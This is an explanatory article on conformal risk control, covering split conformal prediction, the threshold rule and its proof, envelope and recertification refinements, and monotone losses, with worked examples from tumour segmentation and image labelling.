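# Conformal risk control: guarantees on expected loss beyond miscoverage

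## From prediction sets to expected loss

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for deciding how cautious a predictive system should be, such as a program that outlines tumours in scans or tags the objects in photographs. The user chooses a loss, which measures how bad an output is, and the largest average loss they will accept. The method then uses a batch of labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss on the next case within that limit. It makes no assumptions about the quality of the underlying model or the shape of the data distribution. It grew out of conformal prediction, an older technique that limits how often the true answer is missing from a set of candidate answers.

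### Models, calibration cases and exchangeability

A trained model is a function fitted to labelled examples. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use an image classifier, which takes in a photograph and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every class it knows. For a photograph of a fox squirrel, it might output 0.7 for "fox squirrel", 0.2 for "marmot" and much smaller numbers for every other class. These numbers look like probabilities, but they need not match how often the classifier is right. For example, a badly overfitted classifier can output 0.7 on a kind of photograph where it is right half the time.

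The remedy starts from a calibration set of n labelled cases not used in training (about 500 images in Angelopoulos and Bates's example). Training reduces the model's errors on its own training data, so those errors are usually smaller than the ones it will make on new cases. Its errors on the calibration set are a fair sample of its later errors.

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that the system outputs instead of a single answer. The set may be {fox squirrel} for an easy photograph and contain five animals for a blurred one. When the answer is a number, such as a house price, the set is usually an interval, such as 300,000 plus or minus 40,000.

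The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but draws can be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two blue ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first back. The first draw changes the odds for the second, but red-then-blue and blue-then-red both have probability 0.3 (3/5 × 2/4 and 2/5 × 3/4), so the draws are exchangeable. Scans from a hospital that replaced its scanner halfway through the year are generally not exchangeable, because late scans look different from early ones.

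### Split conformal prediction

The most common form of conformal prediction is the split form, so named because it keeps the training data and the calibration data apart. (The full form retrains the model once for every possible answer, which is rarely affordable.) The user first chooses α, the acceptable chance that the set misses the true answer, for instance 0.1. Then:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the answer y fits the input x badly. For the classifier, one minus the number that the model outputs for class y will do.
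2. Compute this score for each of the n calibration cases, with its true answer as y.
3. Sort the n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.85, the set contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. For the squirrel photograph above, the set contains two labels.

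As long as the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the result satisfies

P(true answer missing from the set) ≤ α.

This holds because the score is a fixed function by the time calibration starts, so exchangeable cases have exchangeable scores. If there are no ties, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks, and the probability that it is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score is exactly k/(n+1). With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the formula in step 3 gives k = 451, and the set contains the true answer with probability 451/501, or 90.02%. Using the 450th score, the 90th percentile of the calibration scores, would give 450/501, or 89.8%, slightly below the 90% target. Ties between scores can only make the set more likely to contain the true answer.

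When data are scarce, step 3 can require a score that does not exist. With eight calibration cases and α = 0.1, for example, it requires the ninth smallest of eight scores. The convention is then to set the cutoff to infinity and output every possible answer. The procedure needs at least nine cases to exclude any answer at this α. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that, when no scores are tied, the probability of containing the true answer exceeds 1−α by at most 1/(n+1), so the sets are not needlessly wide.

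The guarantee holds even for a terrible model, but the sets are larger. If the scores were pure noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates point out, each set would be a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time. Such sets would satisfy the guarantee but be useless. A better model or a better score makes the sets smaller.

### Where miscoverage is the wrong error to count

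Miscoverage is the event that the true answer is not in the prediction set. Limiting it makes sense for a photograph with one correct label, but miscoverage is a crude measure for the many answers that have several parts.

When a program marks the pixels of a tumour in a scan, the true answer is a set of pixels, and the program's mask covers it only if the mask contains all of them. A mask that misses one pixel at the rim of a 5,000-pixel tumour therefore counts as miscoverage, just as a blank mask does. Requiring 90% coverage means requiring masks that contain every tumour pixel in nine scans out of ten, and the usual way to get those is to mark a good deal of healthy tissue as well. Image tagging has the same problem. If a photograph contains ten objects, a set of labels that includes nine of them fails just as much as a set that includes none.

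Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, compared the two demands on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with eighty object categories. They set one threshold so that the output would miss at most 10% of an image's true labels on average, and another, by conformal prediction, so that the output would contain all the true labels for 90% of images. The second threshold produced larger sets because it had to satisfy a stricter demand. An output that is complete on 90% of images cannot miss more than 10% of labels on average, but an output that meets the 10% limit may be complete on fewer than 90% of images. The comparison shows that a user who cares only about the average share of missed labels gets extra wrong labels by asking for coverage, not that conformal prediction is a worse method.

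Sometimes the answer is a single label, but some mistakes are worse than others. Bates and colleagues give the stylised example of a system that classifies MRI scans by diagnosis. They assign a loss of 100 when the prediction set leaves out "stroke" for a patient who has had one, and a loss of 0.1 when it leaves out "normal" for a healthy patient. Miscoverage counts both errors equally, although the first loss is a thousand times larger.

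### Loss, threshold and risk

Conformal risk control replaces miscoverage with a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is on one case. In the tagging example, the loss is the share of true labels that the output missed, and its expected value is the false-negative rate. The same definition works for tumour pixels.

The threshold λ sets how cautious the system is, and larger values mean more caution. Suppose the tumour program gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and its mask contains every pixel scoring at least 1−λ. Raising λ can then add pixels to the mask but never removes any. Such outputs are called nested, because the output at a lower λ always lies inside the output at a higher one.

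A tiny scan with four tumour pixels, scoring 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, is enough to see how the loss moves with the threshold.

| Threshold λ | Lowest score in the mask | Tumour pixels found | Share missed | Miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

The share of tumour pixels missed falls in steps as the mask expands to include more of them, whereas miscoverage stays at 1 until the mask includes them all. On this scan, including the lowest-scoring tumour pixel requires raising λ from 0.4 to 0.8, which also adds any healthy tissue that scores between 0.2 and 0.6.

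Both columns fall or stay level from top to bottom, so both losses are monotone. A monotone loss never rises on any single case when the threshold becomes more cautious. If outputs are nested, any loss that counts only what the output missed has this property. The property fails for a loss that counts false alarms, such as the share of marked pixels that are healthy, because a bigger mask can have a bigger share of healthy pixels.

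The method also needs a loss bound and a safe endpoint. The loss bound B is a number that the loss on any case can never exceed. It is 1 when the loss is a share and 100 in the MRI example. The method has to leave room for the worst case because the loss on the new case is unknown in advance. The safe endpoint is the most cautious threshold, at which the loss is known to be at or below the level the user accepts. For the tumour program this is λ = 1, where the mask is the entire image and misses no tumour. Such a mask is useless to a doctor, but it ensures that at least one acceptable setting exists. In practice, the user wants a threshold as far below the endpoint as the data permit.

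The user chooses the loss, and the choice takes some thought. Bates and colleagues also worked with colonoscopy images, where the task is to mark polyps (growths on the wall of the bowel). Suppose an image has two polyps, one of 9,900 pixels and one of 100, and the mask covers all of the first and none of the second. The share of polyp pixels missed is only 1%, even though the mask missed an entire polyp. Bates and colleagues therefore computed the missed share for each polyp separately and averaged the results, which gives this image a loss of 50%. A guarantee on the first loss would have been just as valid mathematically, but it would have let the program miss small polyps with little effect on the loss.

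Risk is the expected value of the loss, and the target level α is the largest risk the user accepts. Write L(λ) for the loss on the new case at threshold λ, and λ̂ for the threshold that the method picks from the calibration set. The aim of conformal risk control is then

E[L(λ̂)] ≤ α.

The expectation runs over the draw of the calibration set as well as the new case, just as the probability does in conformal prediction.

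Coverage is a special case of this. Let the loss be 1 if the true answer is missing from the set and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability that the true answer is missing, so the inequality becomes P(true answer missing) ≤ α, which is exactly the previous method's guarantee. The cutoff on the score serves as λ, because a higher cutoff lets more answers into the set.

The procedure for choosing the cutoff also carries over to other losses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook that the split conformal cutoff is the smallest λ at which the share of calibration cases with a missing answer is at most α − (1−α)/n. For n = 500 and α = 0.1, that limit is 9.82%, or 49 cases, whereas a limit of 10% would allow 50. Split conformal prediction therefore tunes a cutoff until the average loss on the calibration set is slightly below the target, and this description doesn't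 require the loss to be 0 or 1.

Moving from coverage to average loss discards some information. A 10% miscoverage rate means that one prediction set in ten omits the correct answer. A 10% false-negative rate could mean that every mask misses a tenth of its tumour, or that nine masks in ten are perfect and the tenth is blank. The loss on a single scan distinguishes a missed pixel from a missed tumour, but the average loss can stay low despite a blank mask if enough of the others are perfect.

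### Origins

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their co-authors published the first versions of conformal prediction in 1998 and 1999. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split form in 2002, and Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, in 2005. In 2021, Bates and colleagues moved from miscoverage to general losses with risk-controlling prediction sets, drawing on the tolerance regions that statisticians developed in the 1940s. Their procedure handles any monotone loss and guarantees that, for all but a small share δ of calibration sets, the risk of the chosen threshold is at most α. Conformal risk control instead bounds the expected loss, as conformal prediction bounds expected miscoverage. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Adam Fisch, Lihua Lei and Tal Schuster released it as a preprint in 2022 and presented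 it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. In the published version, *Conformal Risk Control*, they describe it as a generalisation of split conformal prediction and its coverage guarantee, and apply it to tasks in computer vision and language processing.

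## How the threshold is chosen and why the risk stays below the target

The average calibration loss at a threshold estimates the risk there, but choosing the smallest threshold whose average loss is at most α can leave the risk above α. Suppose the loss is miscoverage, α is 0.3, and there are ten calibration cases with no tied scores. This rule allows three misses in ten, so the threshold is the seventh smallest score. A new score is at or below that threshold with probability 7/11, so the prediction set misses the true answer 36.4% of the time. The 30% estimate is too low because the rule uses the same ten cases to set the threshold and to estimate its risk.

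### The rule

Conformal risk control adds one more case to the average and gives it the worst possible loss. Write Lᵢ(λ) for the loss on calibration case i at threshold λ. Angelopoulos and colleagues define λ̂ as the smallest λ that satisfies

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α.

If no threshold satisfies the inequality, λ̂ is the safe endpoint. With ten calibration cases, miscoverage as the loss and a target of 0.3, the rule allows at most two misses, because (2+1)/11 is below 0.3 and (3+1)/11 is above it. The cutoff moves up to the eighth smallest score, and the miscoverage rate falls to 3/11, or 27.3%.

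The rule works the same way when losses are fractions. Suppose there are nine calibration scans, the loss bound is 1, the target level is 0.3, and the available thresholds are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and the safe endpoint, 1.

| Threshold λ | Sum of the nine losses | Plain average | (Sum + 1) / 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.456 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.289 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.211 | 0.29 |
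| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.078 | 0.17 |

The plain average of the nine losses first drops below 0.3 at λ = 0.4. Conformal risk control requires the losses to sum to at most 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2, so it picks λ = 0.6.

Rearranging the inequality shows that the extra case lowers the limit on the average calibration loss from α to α − (B − α)/n, which is 7.8 percentage points below the target in this example. With 1,000 scans instead of nine, the margin would be 0.07 points, and the two procedures would nearly always pick almost the same threshold. With very few scans, the inequality can be impossible to satisfy. Even if every calibration loss is zero, the left-hand side is B/(n+1), so the rule returns the safe endpoint whenever n+1 is smaller than B/α.

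Finding λ̂ takes little computation. The model runs once on each calibration case, and its stored outputs determine the losses at every threshold. Because the sum of the losses never rises as λ increases, a binary search finds λ̂ in a few steps. If the search stops slightly above λ̂, the guarantee still holds, because a higher threshold never increases the loss.

### Why the risk stays below the target

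The theorem assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and that the loss is monotone, never exceeds B, and is at most α at the safe endpoint. It also requires right-continuity, a technical condition which means that if a loss drops suddenly at some λ, it takes the lower value at that λ. The tumour program satisfies this condition because the mask includes pixels that score exactly 1−λ.

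The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute in practice, because it depends on the loss of the new case.

1. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average of all n+1 losses, including Lₙ₊₁(λ) for the new case, is at most α. Such a λ exists because each of the n+1 losses is at most α at the safe endpoint, and so is their average. This step uses the safe endpoint.

2. The computable threshold λ̂ is at least as cautious as λ′. Suppose some λ satisfies the rule's inequality. Replacing B by Lₙ₊₁(λ) can only make the left-hand side smaller, so this λ also keeps the average of all n+1 losses at or below α. The smallest λ that does so, λ′, therefore cannot be above λ̂. If no λ satisfies the rule's inequality, λ̂ is the safe endpoint, and nothing lies above that. This step uses the loss bound.

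3. The loss on the new case at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′, because λ̂ is at least as large and the loss never rises with the threshold. This step uses monotonicity, and it needs it on each single case.

4. The expected loss on the new case at λ′ is at most α. Imagine the n+1 loss curves (each one a graph of the loss against λ) in a bag, with nothing to mark which belongs to the new case. The value of λ′ depends only on what is in the bag. Exchangeability makes each of the n+1 curves equally likely to be the new one, so the expected loss at λ′, given the bag, is the average of the n+1 losses at λ′. By the definition of λ′ and right-continuity, that average is at most α. Since this is true of every bag, it is also true on average over bags.

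Steps 3 and 4 together give

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ E[Lₙ₊₁(λ′)] ≤ α.

Suppose a tenth scan joins the nine in the example, with losses of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at the four thresholds. The ten losses sum to 5.0, 2.9, 2.1 and 0.8. The limit for ten losses is 3, so λ′ is 0.4, while λ̂ is 0.6. The loss on the tenth scan is 0.2 at λ̂ and 0.3 at λ′. If the tenth scan were harder, with a loss of 0.8 at λ = 0.4, the sum there would be 3.4 and λ′ would rise to 0.6. It could not rise further, because the nine calibration losses sum to 1.9 at 0.6 and the tenth loss can add at most 1.

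λ′ is needed because the argument in step 4 does not work for λ̂. The rule leaves the new case's loss out of the sum, so λ̂ generally depends on which of the n+1 cases is new, even when the bag stays the same. The new case's loss at λ̂ is therefore not a random draw from one fixed list of n+1 numbers, unlike its loss at λ′.

None of the steps depends on the accuracy of the model, the distribution of the data or the size of n. The losses can even be negative, since step 2 needs only an upper bound. But if the loss is not monotone and can rise with the threshold, step 3 fails and the risk can be far above α.

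### Coverage as a special case

For miscoverage, the loss on a calibration case is 1 if its score is above λ and 0 otherwise, and B is 1. Let m be the number of calibration scores above λ. The rule's inequality becomes (m+1)/(n+1) ≤ α, or m ≤ (n+1)α − 1. The number of scores at or below λ is n − m, so the same condition reads

n − m ≥ (n+1)(1−α).

The smallest λ that satisfies this condition is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, which is the cutoff used in split conformal prediction. When there are too few cases for any finite λ to satisfy the condition, even with zero misses, the rule returns the safe endpoint, which here is the infinite cutoff that split conformal prediction uses by convention.

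A limit on expected loss generally cannot be restated as a limit on miscoverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note. The usual coverage proof uses the new score's rank among all n+1 scores. For a loss such as the share of tumour pixels missed, there may be no single ranking, because the loss curves of two scans can cross. For example, one scan can have the larger loss at λ = 0.2 and the smaller loss at λ = 0.6. The bag argument needs no ranking because it averages the losses.

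### How close the risk comes to the target

A system that always used the safe endpoint would also keep its risk below α, so an upper bound alone does not show that the rule is useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore prove a lower bound as well:

E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≥ α − 2B/(n+1).

With B = 1, α = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration cases, the risk is between 9.8% and 10%. The general-purpose alternative is a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average can differ from its expected value at all thresholds at once. Such inequalities usually leave a margin that shrinks like 1/√n rather than 1/n, which is about 3 percentage points at this sample size.

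The lower bound needs stronger conditions than the upper one. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution, the losses cannot be negative, and for any λ fixed in advance, the probability that a loss jumps at that value must be zero. The condition on jumps usually holds when the model's scores vary continuously. It fails if the model rounds its scores to one decimal place, because many losses then drop together at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The average loss may then fall from well above the target to well below it in one step, so no threshold brings it close to the target.

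The bound also implicitly requires that the least cautious threshold would exceed the limit, so that the rule has to stop before reaching it. For example, a loss that is 0 at every threshold meets all the stated conditions, yet its risk is 0 however large n becomes. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the loss tends to 1 as the threshold becomes less cautious.

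The proof has two margins of B/(n+1). One arises because the rule assumes the worst-case loss for the new case, whose actual loss may be close to zero. The other allows for a jump in the average of the n+1 losses. Under the conditions above, two losses almost never jump at the same λ, so the average drops by at most B/(n+1) at any one λ.

When the loss is miscoverage and no scores are tied, the risk is exactly ⌊(n+1)α⌋/(n+1), where the brackets mean rounding down. The risk falls below α only because of this rounding, so the gap is less than 1/(n+1), half of what the general bound allows.

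Angelopoulos and colleagues state that the factor of 2 cannot be improved for monotone losses in general, but their printed proof appears to contain a counting error. The proof uses losses that fall in two steps. In the simplest version, every loss drops from 1 to ½ at a random point below λ = 0.5, and from ½ to 0 at a random point above it. Take three calibration cases and a target just under ½. The three losses must then sum to less than 1, so at most one of them can still be ½, and λ̂ is the middle of the three points where the losses reach 0. The new case reaches 0 after that point with probability ½, and its loss at λ̂ is then ½. The risk is therefore ¼, which is B/(n+1) below the target, whereas the printed formula gives a gap of ⅜ or more.

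A single margin of B/(n+1) may be enough for every monotone loss. Take any n+1 cases and find the λ at which their total loss falls to (n+1)α − B, the limit that the rule sets for n losses. If the total jumps past the limit, a single case causes the jump. When any other case is the new one, λ̂ is at or below this λ, so the new loss is at least its value at this λ. When the case that jumps is the new one, the other n losses generally meet the limit before the jump, so λ̂ is lower and the new loss still has its higher value. The new losses across the n+1 possibilities therefore add up to at least (n+1)α − B, and dividing by n+1 gives a risk of at least α − B/(n+1). This is a sketch, not a theorem from the paper, and the difference between one margin and two matters little in practice. With B = 1 and 1,000 cases, one margin is 0.1 percentage points and two are 0.2.

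### A loss bound that varies with the threshold

With small calibration sets, the reserve for the new case can take up much of the target. The rule reserves B at every threshold, although the worst possible loss may be much smaller at cautious thresholds. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, replace B by a function B(λ) that no loss can exceed at threshold λ. The inequality becomes

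(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B(λ)) / (n+1) ≤ α.

The proof barely changes, because Step 2 requires only that the new case's loss is at most the amount reserved for it at the same λ. Yeh and colleagues call this a mild generalisation. The name "envelope CRC" comes from a later paper, in which the envelope is the function B(λ).

Suppose the loss in the example with nine scans could never exceed 0.4 at λ = 0.4. The sum would then be 2.6 + 0.4 = 3.0, which meets the limit of 3, so the rule would pick 0.4 instead of 0.6. The user has to know the envelope in advance, from the definition of the loss and the output. The largest loss in the calibration set can't be used instead, because the new case may have a larger one.

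Some losses have no useful envelope. The tumour program may be given a scan in which every tumour pixel scores 0. Its mask would then miss the entire tumour at any λ below the safe endpoint of 1. The worst possible loss is therefore 1 for all those values of λ, so envelope CRC picks the same threshold as the original rule.

### Unused risk and e-values

Even with the sharpest envelope, the rule can leave part of the permitted risk unused. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, show how to calculate the unused part and use it to lower the threshold. Their method uses e-values. An e-value for a hypothesis is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It is like the payout of a one-euro bet against the hypothesis, at odds that give the bettor no profit on average if the hypothesis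 is true. A payout of 50 euros is therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

A limit on risk can be stated using an e-value, a nonnegative random variable whose expected value is at most 1. If a rule's loss is never negative and its expected loss is at most α, then the loss divided by α is an e-value. Conversely, if E is an e-value and a rule's loss never exceeds αE, its expected loss is at most α. For example, if a rule has a risk of 14.2% and a target of 15%, its loss divided by the target has an expected value of about 0.95. Adding 0.05 to this e-value would give another e-value, which would permit larger losses and hence a less cautious threshold.

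The user does not know the data distribution and so cannot compute the 0.95. Bai and Ramdas avoid this problem by working with one bag of n+1 cases at a time. They hold out each case in turn, apply the rule to the other n, and record the loss on the held-out case. Within a bag, exchangeability gives every case the same chance of being the new one, so the expected loss is the plain average of these n+1 losses. Bai and Ramdas prove that a rule which ignores the order of its calibration cases keeps the risk at or below α for every exchangeable distribution if and only if the held-out losses sum to at most (n+1)α for every possible bag.

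The "if" part follows from averaging. For the "only if" part, suppose the sum is too large for one bag. Putting that bag's cases in random order then gives an exchangeable distribution for which the rule's risk exceeds the target.

Exchangeability is too weak an assumption for this result, as Bai and Ramdas show with a single calibration case. Suppose each answer is 0 or 1, α is ½, and the rule predicts that the next answer will equal the calibration answer. If the answers are independent and each is 1 with probability p, the rule errs with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most ½. But if the two answers always differ and each order is equally likely, they are exchangeable and the rule is always wrong.

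The unused risk for a bag is (n+1)α minus the sum of its held-out losses. Bai and Ramdas divide it equally among the n+1 cases, a step they call recertification. For a calibration set D, let A(D) be the threshold of the existing rule. The new threshold is the smallest λ, no larger than A(D), for which every conceivable new case z satisfies

loss of z at λ − loss of z at A(D) ≤ (unused risk for the bag D plus z) / (n+1).

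The new rule still meets the target because, in any bag, each of the n+1 held-out losses rises by at most an equal share of the unused risk, which keeps their sum at or below (n+1)α. By construction, the new threshold is never above the old one, so starting from envelope CRC gives a rule that is never more cautious than conformal risk control on any calibration set. The user can repeat the step.

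Bai and Ramdas work through an example with two kinds of observation, H and L. At a threshold λ between 0 and 1, H has a loss of 1−λ and L has half that loss. There are two calibration observations, and the target is ½. The table gives the threshold that each rule picks for the three possible calibration sets.

| Calibration set | CRC | Envelope CRC | After one round | Limit of many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
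| H and H | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H and L | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.375 |
| L and L | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.125 |

When the calibration set is two Ls, envelope CRC picks a threshold of 0.25. If the new case is H, the bag contains one H and two Ls. Holding out H leaves two Ls, so the threshold is 0.25 and the loss on H is 0.75. Holding out either L leaves one H and one L, so the threshold is 0.4 and the loss on the held-out L is 0.3. The three held-out losses sum to 1.35, which is 0.15 below the limit of 3 × ½ = 1.5. Dividing that 0.15 equally lets each loss rise by 0.05. The loss on H may then rise to 0.80, which permits any threshold down to 0.2. If the new case is L, any threshold down to 0 is permitted. The new threshold has to work for both, so it is 0.2.

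The original rule leaves much more unused here. Its held-out losses in the same bag are ½, ⅙ and ⅙, which sum to 0.83 out of a possible 1.5.

### When no further improvement is possible

Bai and Ramdas call a rule admissible if no other valid rule is at least as bold on every calibration set and strictly bolder on at least one. They compare only rules that ignore the order of the cases and use no randomness. If the thresholds form an interval and each loss is a convex function of λ, repeated recertification converges to an admissible rule. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that rule by at most n/(n+1). This bound is ⅔ in the example with two calibration cases but 50/51 with fifty, so the guaranteed speed of convergence falls as n grows.

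An admissible rule need not be the best one for the user. In the example, the thresholds 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 form another admissible rule. Its threshold is lower than that of the table's limiting rule when both calibration cases are L, and higher when there is one of each. Taking the lower of the two thresholds for each calibration set would break the guarantee, so the user needs a criterion other than admissibility to choose between the rules. An admissible rule may also leave some of the allowed risk unused. For a bag of three Ls, the held-out losses under the limiting rule sum to about 1.31, below the allowed total of 1.5, but lowering the threshold for two Ls any further would push another bag over its allowed total.

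Many common losses fall in steps and are not convex. Each round of recertification is still valid for them, but the process can stop too early. If the number of possible observations is finite, Bai and Ramdas offer another procedure that needs only monotonicity. It goes through all possible calibration sets in a fixed order and lowers each threshold as far as the limits allow while holding the others fixed. One pass produces an admissible rule. The order must not depend on the observed data, because otherwise the user would be choosing among rules after seeing the calibration set.

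### What the improvements gain and cost

Bai and Ramdas tested the rules on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, which form 20 groups of five. A classifier that guesses "rose" can report that single label, the five kinds of flower in its group, or all 100 labels. The loss is 0 if the report contains the true label. Otherwise, it is ½ for each level more general the report would need to be to contain that label. They used 50 calibration images and 16 test images in each split, and averaged the results over 300 random splits.

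The experiment compared two ways of choosing how specific the report should be. With a common setting, every image gets the same specificity, given as a depth from 0 (all labels) to 2 (one label), and the system randomises when the depth is not a whole number. With a confidence-based setting, the report is more specific when the classifier assigns a higher probability to its guess. The table gives the mean loss on the test images and the mean number of labels in the report.

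| Setting | Target | CRC | Envelope CRC | 500 rounds of recertification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2% | 0.04%, 99.50 labels | 1.96%, 77.96 labels | 1.96%, 77.96 labels |
| Common | 15% | 13.94%, 3.72 labels | 14.46%, 3.37 labels | 14.78%, 3.28 labels |
| Confidence-based | 2% | 1.22%, 55.06 labels | 1.22%, 55.06 labels | 1.81%, 51.58 labels |
| Confidence-based | 15% | 14.21%, 10.77 labels | 14.21%, 10.77 labels | 14.95%, 8.92 labels |

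At the 2% target, the 51 losses may sum to at most 1.02. Conformal risk control reserves 1 of this for the new case, so the 50 calibration losses may sum to at most 0.02. Under the common setting, it therefore reports nearly all 100 labels for every image. The envelope removes this problem because it bounds the loss at a given depth by half the depth, which is close to zero at shallow depths. Recertification can then recover almost nothing more.

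Under the confidence-based setting, any value less conservative than the safe endpoint could produce a loss of 1 on some image, so envelope CRC gives the same result as the original rule. All of the improvement comes from recertification, which at the 15% target raises the mean loss from 14.21% to 14.95% and shrinks the mean report by 17%.

That reduction overstates how much more informative the reports become. A report of all 100 labels adds twenty times as much to the mean as a report of five, so making a few of the vaguest reports specific lowers the mean considerably. Bai and Ramdas also computed a score that is 1 for a correct single label, about 0.65 for a correct group, and 0 for an incorrect report or one with all 100 labels. The average score rose from 70.6% to 71.0%, and at the 2% target it rose from 41.9% to 43.6%.

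The amount of computation depends on how much detail about the calibration data the rule uses. One round usually takes little computation. With K possible outcomes for the new case, it evaluates the existing rule on nK altered calibration sets, each with one case replaced. The model needs no retraining, and these evaluations have most of their calculations in common. Further rounds need the rule's threshold on sets with two cases replaced, then three, and so on.

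If the loss depends only on which of a few types a case belongs to, and the starting rule uses only the number of cases of each type, one table covers all these sets. The common setting has three types: a correct guess, a wrong guess in the right group, and a guess in the wrong group. With 50 images, the table has 1,326 entries. Computing 500 rounds took about 0.2 seconds, and the same table was used for every test image.

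The confidence-based setting needs a separate table for each test image, because the calibration images have individual scores. Without simplifications, the table for a calibration set with 14 misclassified images needs about 250,000 entries, and each further misclassified image more than doubles that number. With the simplifications, 500 rounds took about 138 milliseconds per image at the 15% target, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for conformal risk control. Every round produces a valid rule, so stopping early is safe. Fifty rounds recovered at least 95% of the gain in every setting, and a single round recovered between 10% and 26%.

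Even one round needs extra care if the new case's outcome is continuous, such as a house price. The condition on the new threshold must hold for every possible outcome, and checking a finite sample of them does not show that it holds for the rest.

The improvements matter most when calibration data are scarce. They can raise the risk only from its present level to α, and this gap is at most 2B/(n+1) under the conditions of the lower bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, that is 3.9 percentage points with 50 calibration cases and 0.2 points with 1,000. A user with thousands of labelled cases therefore has little to gain from recertification, and the computation it requires with individual scores rises steeply with the number of cases.

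## Losses that fall as the threshold rises

Step 3 of the proof needs a monotone loss. Written out, the condition is that for every case that could occur and every pair of thresholds λ₁ < λ₂,

L(λ₂) ≤ L(λ₁).

The theorem's other conditions are often easy to meet, but monotonicity is harder because it depends on which errors the user wants to count.

### Checking a single case

The theorem applies only if, for every possible fixed input and true answer, the loss never increases as λ rises to the safe endpoint. Because this condition covers every possible case, it has to be proved from the definitions of the loss and the output. Plotting the loss curves of the calibration cases can reveal an increase, but it can't rule one out in other cases.

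The loss must not rise with λ on any individual scan, so a falling average is not enough. Suppose that when λ goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on half of the scans and falls from 0.6 to 0.1 on the other half. The average loss falls from 0.4 to 0.25, but the first half of the scans still fail the check.

Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an extreme example from coin flips. For every case and every threshold below 1, the loss is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and at λ = 1 it is 0. The average loss stays at p until the endpoint and then drops to 0, so it never rises, but the loss on a single case jumps up and down. With enough thresholds to choose from, the rule selects one where the calibration losses happen to be low, while the new case's expected loss there is still p. Only the losses on single cases violate the monotonicity condition, although Aldirawi, Li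 and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, call this loss non-monotone because its average is p below the endpoint and 0 at it.

The older method of Bates and colleagues requires only that the average loss be monotone, because it computes an upper confidence bound on that average at each threshold and never compares the losses of a single case at different thresholds.

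### Two ways to make a loss monotone

The tumour program's loss is monotone because its masks are nested and the loss counts only what they miss. More generally, Bates and colleagues require that if an output S lies inside another output S′, the loss of S′ is at most the loss of S. The user can design any nested family of outputs that suits the task.

A clean-up step can easily break nesting by accident, making the same loss function non-monotone. Suppose the tumour program removes specks by keeping only the largest connected patch of marked pixels. At λ = 0.4, the largest patch may be the tumour, with 300 pixels. At λ = 0.5, a patch of healthy tissue elsewhere may have grown to 400 pixels and replaced it, so the share of the tumour missed jumps from 0 to 1.

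The alternative is to give the system a harmless action that it takes more often as λ rises. For example, a classifier can withhold its answer unless its confidence is above λ. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right or withheld one, then the loss for a wrong answer with confidence 0.8 drops from 1 to 0 when λ reaches 0.8. The loss for a right answer is 0 at every λ. The same approach works for text from a language model, where the harmless action may be a refusal.

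Withholding an answer must have a loss of 0 here. A right answer already has a loss of 0, so if withholding it had a positive loss, raising the threshold could increase the loss. The answer itself must also stay the same as λ changes. If the system responded to a higher threshold by trying a different answer, it could replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The four original losses

Angelopoulos and colleagues first demonstrated conformal risk control on four tasks, using models available in 2022. The loss in each task lies between 0 and 1.

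**Tumour pixels.** Let Y be the set of true tumour pixels and C(λ) the mask. The loss is the missed share,

L(λ) = 1 − |Y ∩ C(λ)| / |Y|,

where the bars count the pixels in a set. Only the overlap in the numerator depends on λ, and it never shrinks. (A scan with no tumour gives 0/0, so the user has to define its loss separately, most naturally as 0.) The experiment used gut polyps from five public image collections and a segmentation model called PraNet.

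**Image labels.** The formula is the same, but here Y is the set of objects in a photograph and C(λ) is the set of labels the system outputs. The photographs came from MS COCO and the scores from a classifier called TResNet.

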